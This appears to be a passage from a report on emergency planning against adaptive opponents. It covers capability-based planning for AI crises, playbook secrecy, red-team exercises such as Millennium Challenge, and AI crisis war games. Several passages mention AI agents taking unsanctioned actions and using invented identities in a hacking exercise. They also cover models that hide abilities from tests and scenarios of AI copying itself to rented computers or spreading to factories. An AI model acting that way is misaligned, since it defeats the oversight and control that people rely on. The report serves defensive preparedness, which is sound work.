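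Two other parts of the new policy matter more for AI. The strategy calls for realistic assessments in place of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official could use that phrase to exclude any loss of control over an AI system, though agents have already taken unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking exercise. The 2025 order also requires a national register that quantifies "natural and malign risks" and helps guide budgets. The strategy still described this register as a future project. Once it exists, its figures for attacks will have the same weakness as the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, because spending on defences will change them.

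Britain has had such a register for years, ranking risks, including attacks, by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. It also treats AI as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. Ranking can fail even for passive hazards and viruses. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease, such as COVID-19, that people without symptoms could spread.

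### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to start from what a government must be able to do. Suppose an AI model copies itself to rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether that agency could legally order the computers shut down, even if they do not know how likely this scenario is.

The first step is to write scenarios that cover more than the current worry. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they set three axes with two values each, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The cyber axes are whether someone intends the outcome, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the system acts alone or needs a person's approval. Planners therefore have to consider,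 for example, an unintended attack by a widely available system that acts alone, even if they think it unlikely. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe. Filling every combination would give 32 scenarios, but the grid in the paper has 28.

Next, the team listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. One, for example, pairs the action "contain" with the target "an AI system's computing power." For each combination of capability and scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions, called gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the capability's effectiveness and its harm to others on three-point scales.

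Finally, a government chooses a decision rule and counts the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | meets a need, helps at least partly and does no severe harm to others |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm to others |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
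| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | does the same as under the load-bearing rule, in a scenario that threatens human existence |

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions satisfied in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use, the highest of any capability. Coordination therefore seems to help in most crises but rarely to end one. Emergency managers say roughly the same about the base section of an all-hazards plan.

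The pilot also compared what each class of scenario required with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber. Health agencies and cyber response teams already exist and can take on part of the new work. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of these capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

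If a response needs 12 things to work and each has an independent 90% chance, all of them work only 28% of the time ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$), compared with 73% if it needs three. This calculation may be too pessimistic, since shutting down half of an agent's copies could still limit the damage, or too optimistic if the opponent can look for the weakest of the 12.

These results are a demonstration, not yet a guide to spending. Mengesha and colleagues did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities and gave each one at most two ratings. They say they consider the rankings tentative. To complete the grid, several experts would have to rate each of 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, and the team names experts' time as the main limit.

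More raters would not fix two problems that matter for strategic opponents. The first is that the axis for intended and unintended outcomes applies to power concentration, biology and cyber, but not to loss of control. The loss-of-control scenarios vary instead by how concentrated the technology is, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The pilot therefore cannot show whether an AI agent that works against its responders requires more capabilities than one that only malfunctions. Adding the intent axis to these scenarios would only partly help, because an agent can adapt to responders without anyone intending harm. A better axis would be whether the threat changes its behaviour in response to countermeasures.

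The rating procedure has a similar gap. Raters divide each scenario into a sequence of moments, find the earliest one at which a capability could be used, and judge how well it would work then. The procedure does not require them to consider what the opponent would do differently if it knew the government had that capability. A capability that seems decisive when the opponent's actions are fixed in advance may lose much of its value once an opponent prepares for it.

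### China's shared framework and RAND's separate plan

China has added AI to its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases for every emergency. Officials first work on prevention and get ready, then monitor for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued response guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines use the same four phases, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

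Officials who have used the four phases for floods will know their roles in an AI emergency, which is the usual advantage of an all-hazards system. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and less with preventing catastrophes. They propose requiring AI developers to commit in advance to testing for dangerous capabilities and to taking specified precautions when a model crosses a threshold. These tests would serve the prevention and monitoring phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

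Regular tests at announced thresholds help detect ordinary malfunctions and judge what a criminal could do with a model, but they are weaker evidence about a model that recognises tests and hides its abilities. The four phases could include surprise tests or monitoring of models in use, though both would require more staff and more access to companies' systems.

RAND, an American research organisation, chose a narrower subject in *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* (2025). Mengesha and colleagues say that such work covers one class of threat in depth and leaves out the rest. A specialised plan can detail matters that a general one would reduce to a paragraph, such as who may order a data centre to disconnect. Its main risk is that people will not use it if an incident first looks like something else, such as a routine outage or an ordinary hack.

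### An annex or a separate plan

At the start of an emergency, as in the American outages of November 2026, responders often do not know whether they face an adversary. Officials with one plan for accidents and another for adversaries would have to choose between them before they knew the cause. Separate plans may also rely on the same engineers and generators without anyone noticing. A general plan with an adversary annex avoids both problems, because everyone starts the same way and activates the annex when signs of an adversary appear.

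This arrangement is weak because responders cannot undo some of their first steps. By the time they activate the annex, they may have sent every spare crew to one town and published the location of the staging area. Some precautions against an opponent therefore belong in the base plan, even though most emergencies will not involve one.

Planners can decide function by function. Suppose a precaution has an extra cost of $c$ when there is no opponent and saves $b$ on balance when there is one. If the chance of an opponent is $q$, taking the precaution from the start is worthwhile when

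$$q > \frac{c}{b + c}.$$

In an invented example, preparing a second staging area costs 1 and saves 49, which gives a threshold of 2%. Holding back fire crews costs 10 and saves 40, for a threshold of 20%. Keeping a payment system closed until investigators have found the cause costs 60 and saves 60, for a threshold of 50%. A planner who thought that 5% of serious outages involved an opponent would put the second staging area in the base plan and the other two precautions in the annex. A planning team could use its own estimates instead.

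A separate plan is easier to justify for powers that no ordinary emergency requires. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in global catastrophes. The other four were needed only in scenarios that threatened human existence, and all were forms of containment: cutting off computing power, models, systems in use or infrastructure. These four require legal authority, specialists and agreements with companies, all arranged beforehand. But cutting off a large data centre could also interrupt hospitals and payments, so those running the containment plan would have to call on the general plan within hours.

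Someone also has to be responsible for the work. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. Neither step requires many resources. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, when governments built their networks of contacts mid-crisis. They add that no institution in Britain is responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require across all departments.

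In the United States, the general plan may need attention before anyone adds an annex. The White House wants states and towns to take over more preparedness work. But the journalist Alex Brown (2026) reported in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that FEMA is rebuilding after a year of upheaval and states do not know what federal support they can count on. A county that can't staff its shelters will get little benefit from a detailed annex on hostile AI agents, and would probably do better to spend the money on the shelters first.

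## Writing playbooks that an attacker may read

Emergency planners usually want as many people as possible to know the plan. Crews who know where to gather arrive sooner, and residents who know the evacuation route use it. An attacker can use the same information to prepare, and doesn't need a copy of the plan if responders do the same thing every time. The British Army learned this in Northern Ireland, where its opponents spent years watching its routines.

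### Warrenpoint, 27 August 1979

That afternoon a Land Rover and two four-tonne lorries were taking paratroopers to Newry along a road near Warrenpoint. The road ran beside a narrow stretch of water. On the other side, about 200 yards away, was the Republic of Ireland, where British troops could not pursue anyone. The army knew the road was dangerous and often put it out of bounds, but sometimes used it so that its convoys would not follow a pattern.

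Members of the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group, were watching from the far bank. At 16:40, as the last lorry passed a trailer of straw parked in a lay-by, they set off a bomb hidden in the load and killed six soldiers. Trailers often stood in the lay-by, according to ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces, so this one had aroused no suspicion.

The response was quick and orderly. Royal Marines on patrol nearby heard the explosion and reported it by radio. More paratroopers drove out from Newry and blocked the road on both sides to keep civilians away. Helicopters brought a medical team and Lieutenant Colonel David Blair, who took command. The soldiers set up their control point beside a stone gatehouse, the obvious place for one, and everyone who arrived went there.

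The IRA had studied what the army did after a bombing and hidden a second bomb in the gatehouse. It exploded at 17:12, as a helicopter was taking off with the wounded, and killed another 12 soldiers, including Blair. The army lost more soldiers in the attack than in any other incident of the conflict. Soldiers firing across the water also killed a British civilian.

Accounts disagree about details such as the size of the bombs. According to The Journal's *IRA bomb attack at Narrow Water that killed 18 British soldiers*, nobody has ever faced charges over the attack, and a review body is to investigate it. No trial has therefore tested the evidence of how the bombers planned it, but the position of the second bomb and the half-hour delay fit the usual account well.

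The army had varied its route but still responded to explosions in the same way. After the first explosion, the soldiers mostly did what a good manual would recommend for an accident, and the bombers only needed to predict where they would gather. Searching the gatehouse first might have saved the 12, but it would also have delayed help for the wounded.

### What responders changed

Other bombers have used the same method. In January 1997, Eric Rudolph bombed an abortion clinic near Atlanta. A second bomb exploded outside about an hour later and injured several people, some of whom had come to deal with the first. When Rudolph attacked an Atlanta nightclub the following month, police searched the area and found the second bomb before it exploded. The bombers who attacked Bali in 2002 relied on the predictable behaviour of survivors instead. One bomb inside a bar drove people into the street,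 where there was a much larger one in a van.

Many emergency services now teach their crews to look for secondary devices before setting up a control point, to spread out and to avoid the most obvious place to gather. In Northern Ireland, a specialist search team became a normal part of the response to any suspected bomb, because the IRA often set booby traps nearby to kill the bomb disposal officer. After 1980, very few bombs there killed or wounded more than one or two soldiers. Better drills, especially keeping soldiers apart, probably contributed, but the army also got better at jamming radio signals and finding bombs.

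### Intruders who follow the incident response

Computer intruders can watch the response from inside. FBI and CISA's advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated with foreign partners in July 2025) describes a criminal group that frequently joins its victims' incident calls and searches staff emails and chat messages for signs that someone has noticed the intrusion. The group probably does this to learn how the security team is hunting it and to prepare new ways in. Some of the intruders create new accounts on the victim's network, backed by fake social media profiles.

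The group also studies procedures. Its members call a company's help desk to learn how employees reset a password. They then collect the details the procedure requires, call again and get the password reset. The help desk may follow its playbook correctly on both calls.

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advises ransomware victims to isolate their systems in a coordinated way and to communicate through separate channels, such as phone calls, to avoid alerting the intruders. This is sensible if the intruders are reading the company's email. But Scattered Spider specialises in impersonating people by phone and sometimes takes over their numbers, so responders also need to check who they are speaking to.

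Backups are another predictable part of the response, since a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay. A consultant at the security company Check Point told ITWeb that attackers increasingly sabotage backups before they encrypt anything. Geetoo's company blog post *A ransomware attack doesn’t start with encryption. It starts with wiping backups* reports that attackers targeted the backups of 89% of the organisations hit, based on 2025 data. Many of these attempts must fail. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims, 66% of those whose data was encrypted used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier.

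Attackers also choose when to strike. In 2021, after an attack over the Fourth of July holiday, the FBI and CISA warned in *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* that serious attacks were happening when offices were closed. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases from the year to October 2025, found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Business hours (8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday) make up only 50 of the week's 168 hours, so attacks at random times would fall outside them 70% of the time. Still, the figures mean that attacks were about three times as frequent per hour outside business hours as within them.

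Sophos found these attacks spread almost evenly over the week, which suggests that attackers prefer nights to weekends. Another security company, Semperis, reported in a 2025 survey that 52% of attacks fell on a weekend or holiday, which seems to conflict with Sophos's finding. But Semperis also describes the 52% as the share of organisations targeted at those times. If that description is correct, the figure might show no preference for weekends, because an organisation attacked twice on random days has a 49% chance of at least one weekend attack.

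The survey is more useful on what defenders do. Of the organisations with a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks, 78% cut the centre's staffing by at least half at weekends and on holidays. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the main reason was to give employees time off. Staffing one position around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, and more to cover leave, which is a lot for a small company.

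### Auditing a playbook

To find such weaknesses before an attacker does, planners can go through the playbook and ask what an opponent with a copy would do with each place, time, threshold, channel and authority it mentions. The table gives an invented example of each.

| What the plan says | What an opponent could do | Possible change | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place:** all crews gather in the town hall car park | Get there first | List several sites, choose on the day and search before use | Slower assembly |
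| **Time:** one analyst covers the night | Strike at night | Add staff, or let software isolate machines automatically | Wages, or more needless shutdowns |
| **Threshold:** an alarm trips at 5% abnormal activity | Stay at 4%, or trip it on purpose | Also count small excesses over several days | More false alarms |
| **Channel:** responders meet on the company's video system | Listen in | Use a separate system and verify everyone on it | Delay, and some people left out |
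| **Authority:** only the director can order a shutdown | Wait until the director is on a flight, or impersonate the director | Name deputies and call back to confirm orders | More people who could misuse the power |

The threshold row shows how much a change can achieve against an opponent who knows about it. Suppose abnormal activity is usually 1%, and a patient attacker raises it to 4%, which never trips the alarm. The security team could add a second rule that keeps a running total. Each day, the rule adds any excess over 2% or subtracts any shortfall, never going below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 10 points. An attacker who stays at 4% adds 2 points a day and trips this alarm on the fifth day. An attacker who knows both rules can stay at 2% indefinitely, but causes only 1 point of extra activity instead of 3.

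Defenders could also draw a secret threshold at random each day from between 2% and 6%. Activity of 4% then has an even chance of tripping the alarm each day, and only a 3% chance of going unnoticed for five days. The drawback is that innocent activity of 3% also trips the alarm a quarter of the time.

The authority row matters even when nobody intends harm. A rule that two people must approve a change gives little protection against an AI agent that can impersonate one of them. An agent in AISI's hacking exercise used several invented identities.

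A finished audit lists the plan's weaknesses in order, so it needs more protection than the plan itself.

### Secrecy, variation and designs that survive exposure

Keeping the plan secret is the simplest remedy and slows an attacker's research, but hundreds of people may need to know an emergency plan, and some will forward it or leave their jobs. Secrecy also doesn't hide habits that anyone can watch. The IRA could work out the army's procedures by watching soldiers, and Scattered Spider learns a help desk's rules by asking its staff.

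Cryptographers stopped relying on secret methods long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key, which its users can change easily. This suggests judging anything confidential in a playbook by how quickly responders could change it after a leak. They can replace a password in minutes and choose another assembly point in an hour. But if the plan depends on nobody knowing where the only backup generator is, a single leak could do damage for years.

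Some defences do not depend on secrecy. The FBI and CISA recommend backups that nobody can alter, kept separately from the original data and tested regularly. An intruder who knows that a disconnected copy exists still cannot delete it over the network. The intruder could corrupt the original data and wait for the company to back up the corrupted version, so the company also needs to keep older copies. That requires more storage, and restoring an old copy loses recent work.

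Variation helps when responders cannot protect everything at once. In the early 1980s, a soldier in Northern Ireland died on a patrol that had used the same route and formation at the same time for several days. The army came to patrol in several small teams, on routes that crossed and doubled back, and it recorded the routes so that commanders could spot their own habits. The IRA sometimes watched for weeks to confirm a pattern, but called off an attack if the pattern changed, mainly because it feared the army had discovered the plan. Short-lived checkpoints at irregular times also caught far more than permanent ones, which became targets. But each short-lived checkpoint worked only briefly, because word spread after a few cars had passed through.

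Varying a routine can also send people somewhere more dangerous, as it did at Warrenpoint, where the convoy took a dangerous road partly to avoid being predictable. Planners should therefore rule out the options they would regret using before choosing at random among the rest.

A reserve option is a measure the opponent does not expect, such as Hong Kong's purchase of shares in 1998. It usually surprises opponents only once, and because few people know about it, few have practised using it. For example, a spare messaging system that nobody has logged into for a year may fail when the company needs it.

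### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide when and where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and send dog patrols through its terminals. Researchers at the University of Southern California had built it because people are bad at making random choices. For example, a person drawing up a schedule tends to avoid repeating yesterday's choice, and an observer can exploit this.

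ARMOR treats the problem as an attacker-defender game. It assumes that attackers can watch long enough to learn how often the police guard each place, but cannot know where officers will be on a given day. It calculates the frequencies that give the police the best outcome once attackers have responded to them. As in the two-site example, places where an attack would do more harm get more cover. The program then draws each day's schedule at random, using those frequencies.

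Suppose the police can cover two of five equally important roads. If they always choose the same two, an attacker who has watched them can take another road and face no checkpoint. If they choose at random each day, every road has a checkpoint 40% of the time, and knowing this does not help the attacker choose a safer one. The method can therefore be public as long as the day's draw stays secret. Random choice loses its value against an attacker who can look at the roads just before setting out and change plans.

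It is much harder to establish whether ARMOR prevented any attacks. Gunmen attacked people in the airport's terminals in 2002, before the program began, and in 2013, after it began, but two attacks are far too few for a comparison. If attacks came at random once every ten years on average, a five-year period would pass without one about 61% of the time, even if the checkpoints had no effect. Officers found guns at the checkpoints, but this mostly shows how well they caught ordinary offenders, and the number of guns found could also change with staffing or traffic.

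The researchers could compare schedules in simulations and in laboratory games with volunteers playing the attacker. These tests can show that ARMOR's schedules are harder to exploit than simpler ones if attackers value the targets roughly as the model assumes, but not that real terrorists value them that way or that the checkpoints kept any of them away. A planner's case for random checkpoints rests mainly on the logic and on the low cost of rearranging patrols that the police were going to run anyway.

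### What to keep public

Being unpredictable makes responders slower and more likely to make mistakes. If 20 crews each have a 2% chance of going to the wrong place because the assembly point changes, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. Crews also train less well for a procedure that keeps changing, and neighbouring towns cannot coordinate with a plan they have never seen. Most emergencies involve no attacker, so responders would face these problems nearly every time and rarely benefit. It therefore makes sense to vary only the details an opponent could exploit and keep the rest of the routine fixed.

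Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. A hospital manager who reads the county plan may notice that two shelters depend on the same generator. If a plan gives officials the power to cut off a data centre, legislators and courts need to know who holds that power, what limits it and how anyone can challenge its use. Otherwise, officials could cite the threat of a clever opponent as a reason to hide a plan that is illegal or bad.

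These parts should stay public, along with what residents are supposed to do and where they can get help. Some rules also work only because people know them, such as a deposit guarantee. Exact alarm thresholds, staff rosters, private contact numbers and the day's assembly point can stay confidential, since the public gains little from knowing them. Independent inspectors should still see them, so that somebody outside the organisation can check that they make sense. (What officials should announce while an attack is under way is a separate problem.)

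AI makes publishing detailed plans riskier. Many plans have been partly protected because they are long, dull and scattered across hundreds of websites, and an attacker had to find the right one and read it. An AI system can read them all, compare them with staff directories and council minutes, and pick out a town whose plan depends on one building or official. Taking an old plan offline does not help much if someone has already copied it.

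There is still little evidence that attackers do this. In their 2025 caseload, Sophos's responders confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a fake video that the recipient reported. But Sophos says such use is nearly impossible to prove in most phishing emails. Its data also ends nine months before AISI's exercise, in which an agent did this kind of research. Planners should probably assume that an opponent has read anything they have published.

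A town can also ask an AI system to go through its playbook line by line and suggest how an opponent would use it, which makes the audit affordable for places with no security staff. The system may miss local facts, such as a car park that floods, and may suggest threats no real attacker would bother with, so someone who knows the town has to check the results. If the town includes the confidential parts of the plan, it needs to know who else can see what it uploads.

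## Testing plans against an opponent free to choose

Auditing a playbook can show its weaknesses, but not how the people who use it will cope, so organisations hold exercises. Most exercises follow a script, but in free play an opposing team chooses its own actions and may win.

### How a scripted drill runs

The organisers of a drill set objectives, such as opening an emergency centre within an hour. They then write a master list of events, with a time, a message and an expected response for each. At 10:15, for example, a caller reports a smell of chlorine, and the duty officer should alert the fire service. RIEMA's *Exercise Plan* (2020), a template from Rhode Island's emergency management agency, sets out who does what during the drill. Simulators follow the list and play people such as reporters or relatives, while evaluators record how well the staff perform. Afterwards, following FEMA's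 guidance, the organisers write a report on strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions.

A drill like this is good for finding wrong phone numbers, a generator that will not start, or two officials who both think they are in charge. Because the list is fixed, the organisers can repeat the drill a year later and see whether the staff have become faster.

Other rules keep the exercise on schedule. A handbook from ShakeOut, which promotes earthquake drills, lets controllers prompt players to act so that the exercise can continue. Missouri SEMA's *Situation Manual*, a template for discussion exercises, tells players to assume that events occur as presented. This is reasonable for an earthquake. But if the list of planned events has an intruder using a stolen account at 11:00, and a player disables the account at 10:30, the controllers can only cancel the event, which ends the attack, or ignore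 what the player did, whereas a real intruder would try something else.

### What the opposing team needs

The opposing team, usually called the red team, needs a goal of its own, such as stealing the payroll file. A team told only to help test the plan has no reason to look for an easier way in. The team also needs the resources a real opponent might have. The rules should keep the exercise safe and legal, but they should not shield the defenders' favourite measures from attack. Umpires judge the results, and the organisers decide beforehand what will happen if the red team wins early.

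Fight Club International, a military gaming group, compared scripted and human opponents in a computer game. It found the scripted opponent useful for learning basic tactics quickly. When players faced a human opponent, they concentrated more on outwitting them.

Free play can change how an organization defends itself. In 1997 a red team from America's National Security Agency tested the Defense Department in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the exercise was part of the reason the department formed a joint task force to defend its networks.

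### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about free play concerns a US military experiment that ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, puts its cost at $250 million. It involved 13,500 service members, some in computer simulations and some in live manoeuvres. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American team of 350 (Blue) faced a team of 90 (Red) representing a country that resembled Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the experiment, chose the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper to lead Red and announced that Red could win.

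*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes how Red prepared. Red sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights because Blue could intercept its radio messages. On 26 July, about two-thirds of the planes assigned to the attack rehearsed it over land. Blue did not react, although it had already noted signs of training for a simultaneous missile strike on a major ship in an intelligence summary. Early the next day, more American landing ships entered the Gulf, and Van Riper decided to strike first. Red attacked with missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. By Zenko's account, it sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in ten minutes or less.

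This threatened the rest of the programme. The real troops waiting to practise landings, and their aircraft, were available for only 36 hours, so Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships. According to Van Riper, they counted only four ships as destroyed, basing that number on the minimum Blue needed to continue. The table lists some of the other limits in his report.

| Limit on Red | Controllers' reason |
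|---|---|
| It could not start major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | There were too few staff for a 24-hour game |
| It could not shoot down two aircraft bringing in or supporting Blue's forces | For at least one of them, a computer run of Blue's deployment could not be changed |
| It could not use chemical weapons | This was out of character for Red's commander, and later, Blue's response would have been too secret to play |
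| It had to surrender two of four islands | Blue did not have enough forces to attack them all |
| It had to reveal its commander's location | Blue could not find him |

On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

Kernan gave his side in a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships had to use training lanes near the coast, and the computer copied their positions, so the virtual fleet was within sight of the enemy shore instead of over the horizon. Engineers had also switched off some of the ships' defences in the model because they kept firing at commercial traffic. Van Riper's report partly answers the point about defences. An expert rejudged the battle without the air-launched missiles, which the model did not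 let Blue shoot down, and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. But this does not address the fleet's position. The sinking is therefore weak evidence about how a real carrier would fare. It is better evidence about Blue's staff, who had seen signs of the attack and done nothing.

Kernan denied fixing the outcome and argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. He said an experiment had to test certain ideas in a limited time, so the controllers sometimes had to intervene. This distinction weakens his case, because troops can learn from an exercise with a fixed ending, but a result decided in advance is not evidence for or against the hypothesis an experiment is meant to test. The command's final report, which Zenko quotes, conceded that "the end state was scripted". Van Riper was not neutral either, since he had doubted the new ideas from the start,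 but the report supports him on this point.

The experiment was still useful. Despite the scripted victory, Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, called the experiment a great lesson and later had at least 20 red teams set up.

Refloating the ships was reasonable, given how many people were waiting, but treating what followed as part of the same test was a mistake. The controllers could have recorded Red's win, announced a new game and used it only for training. Kernan said he would prefer to test most concepts in simulation, where organisers can stop, reset and repeat. Yanoschik, who worked on army experiments, warns that participants lose confidence in a simulation if controllers override its results without agreed procedures. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) describes an older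 example. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy lost several carriers in its own war game. The umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending senior officers, and the real battle went much as the game had.

### Cygnus and the choice of script

A pandemic exercise doesn't need a red team to play the virus, but its script can still leave out the hardest decisions. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already widespread. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic and identified problems in areas such as social care.

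Because the scenario started so late, nobody had to decide whether to stop the outbreak early through mass testing, contact tracing, border controls or a lockdown, which were the main questions in early 2020. The scenario also used influenza, whereas someone asked to find the disease that would cause Britain's plans the most trouble might well have chosen one that spreads without symptoms. (Planning now covers all five routes of transmission, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).) A red team can therefore improve a scripted exercise while the organisers are writing the scenario, even if it has no role on the day.

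Cygnus exposed serious problems, but by June 2020 the government had fully acted on only eight of its 22 lessons. A successor, Exercise Pegasus, ran over three main days, and the Cabinet Office aims to publish a report on it in winter 2026.

### Live attacks on banks

Financial regulators have made tests against an opponent free to choose its moves fairly routine. The Bank of England launched its CBEST testing scheme in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with the TIBER-EU framework in 2018. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the institutions that regulators select to run such tests, generally at least once every three years.

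These tests are threat-led, meaning they imitate the criminals or states most likely to attack a particular bank. A specialist firm first studies who might attack and how. A red team then attacks the bank's live systems, for at least 12 weeks under the EU rules. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the test, so the security team has to treat each alarm as potentially real.

If the red team gets stuck, the control group can give it help, such as a working password, so that the test also covers what happens after a break-in. This resembles refloating the ships, but the testers record the help and don't credit the red team with breaking in on its own.

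Afterwards, the attackers and defenders replay the attack together. The red team might explain that it stole a password on day 3 and took over a server on day 9. The defenders could then check their logs and find that an analyst wrongly dismissed a relevant alarm on day 5. They can work out what would have helped the analyst and test it. In a scripted drill, by contrast, the organisers already know which alarm matters.

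The Bank of England's summaries of recent CBEST tests mostly describe ordinary problems, such as weak control of accounts, systems missing security updates, and staff who are deceived. The anonymous summaries are useful lists of weaknesses, but they do not show how often a real attack would succeed, because regulators choose which firms to test.

In a threat-led test, a red team that imitates known attackers may miss a new method, so the European framework also allows for a more speculative scenario. Testing live systems can disrupt service to a bank's customers, so the control group must be able to stop the test at any time.

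### Exercises on AI crises

RAND ran a game called "Robot Insurgency" four times, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that current or former officials took 17 of the 50 places and analysts the rest. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, advising the president. Each game lasted two hours and required no preparation.

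In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, investigators had traced it to AI agents that were spreading around the world and taking control of factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed (the next section discusses how to establish who is responsible). In all four games they wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it and did not know which systems to disconnect first. They also wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China. In the two games where players discussed how the public should respond, they disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some measures, such as isolating data centres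 that the attack might have reached, seemed worthwhile whoever was responsible.

These games are a cheap way to find missing plans and powers, but RAND wrote both rounds in advance, so the agents spread in the second round whatever the players had decided in the first. The players could not find out whether isolating a data centre would have worked, or whether the agents would have moved to another one first. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players new capabilities or ready-made playbooks. That would show whether people can use them, but testing whether they work would require an opponent that reacts. RAND could ask two or three people to play the agents and choose their moves between rounds.

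Other exercises have followed. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten more games, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. In Canada, participants from government, universities and business spent a day on scenarios for CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

AI companies are also preparing for a disaster, mainly for the public and political reaction. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what the public and politicians might do after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The work focused mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through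 a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may also hold technical exercises, but outsiders cannot judge those from this account.

In 2026 the British government set up a dedicated team to challenge its National Capabilities Assessment, which compares its preparedness with worst-case scenarios. The Cabinet Office says this was the first such team and that its sessions covered all 23 response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency. Challenging officials' claims can expose wishful thinking, such as two departments relying on the same helicopters, but it does not show how an opponent would react to the plan. The government has published few details of what the team found.

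### Choosing and judging an exercise

A planner could choose an exercise in five steps:

1. Write down which decision the exercise should inform, and which result would change it. If no result would, the exercise is only training, and a script is fine.
2. Apply the four tests from the first section to the threat. If it is passive, use a script. If it can anticipate or hide, let someone play it freely, at least from the point where it would notice the response.
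3. Pick the cheapest format that can answer the question. A discussion can show who has the power to disconnect a data centre, but only a live test can show whether the switch works.
4. Agree on the red team's goal, resources and limits before the start, and on what will happen if it wins. Keep a record of every time the controllers overrule a result.
5. Give each finding an owner, a deadline and the money to fix the problem. Then repeat the attack that worked, and let the red team try a new one.

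The record from step 4 can also help explain why a red team never wins. If a plan stops capable attackers 80% of the time, it has only an 11% chance of stopping them in ten independent exercises in a row ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). Ten straight red-team defeats therefore suggest that the plan's success rate is above 80%, or that the red team is too weak or too restricted. A red team that always wins may have unrealistic resources.

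Another bad sign is controllers approving every surprise in advance. In Millennium Challenge, the simulation was tied to real-world systems, so Red had to give notice of its ballistic missile launches and keep to set times of day. Safety staff may need to know about a dangerous move beforehand, but the defenders' managers should not be able to veto it to avoid embarrassment.

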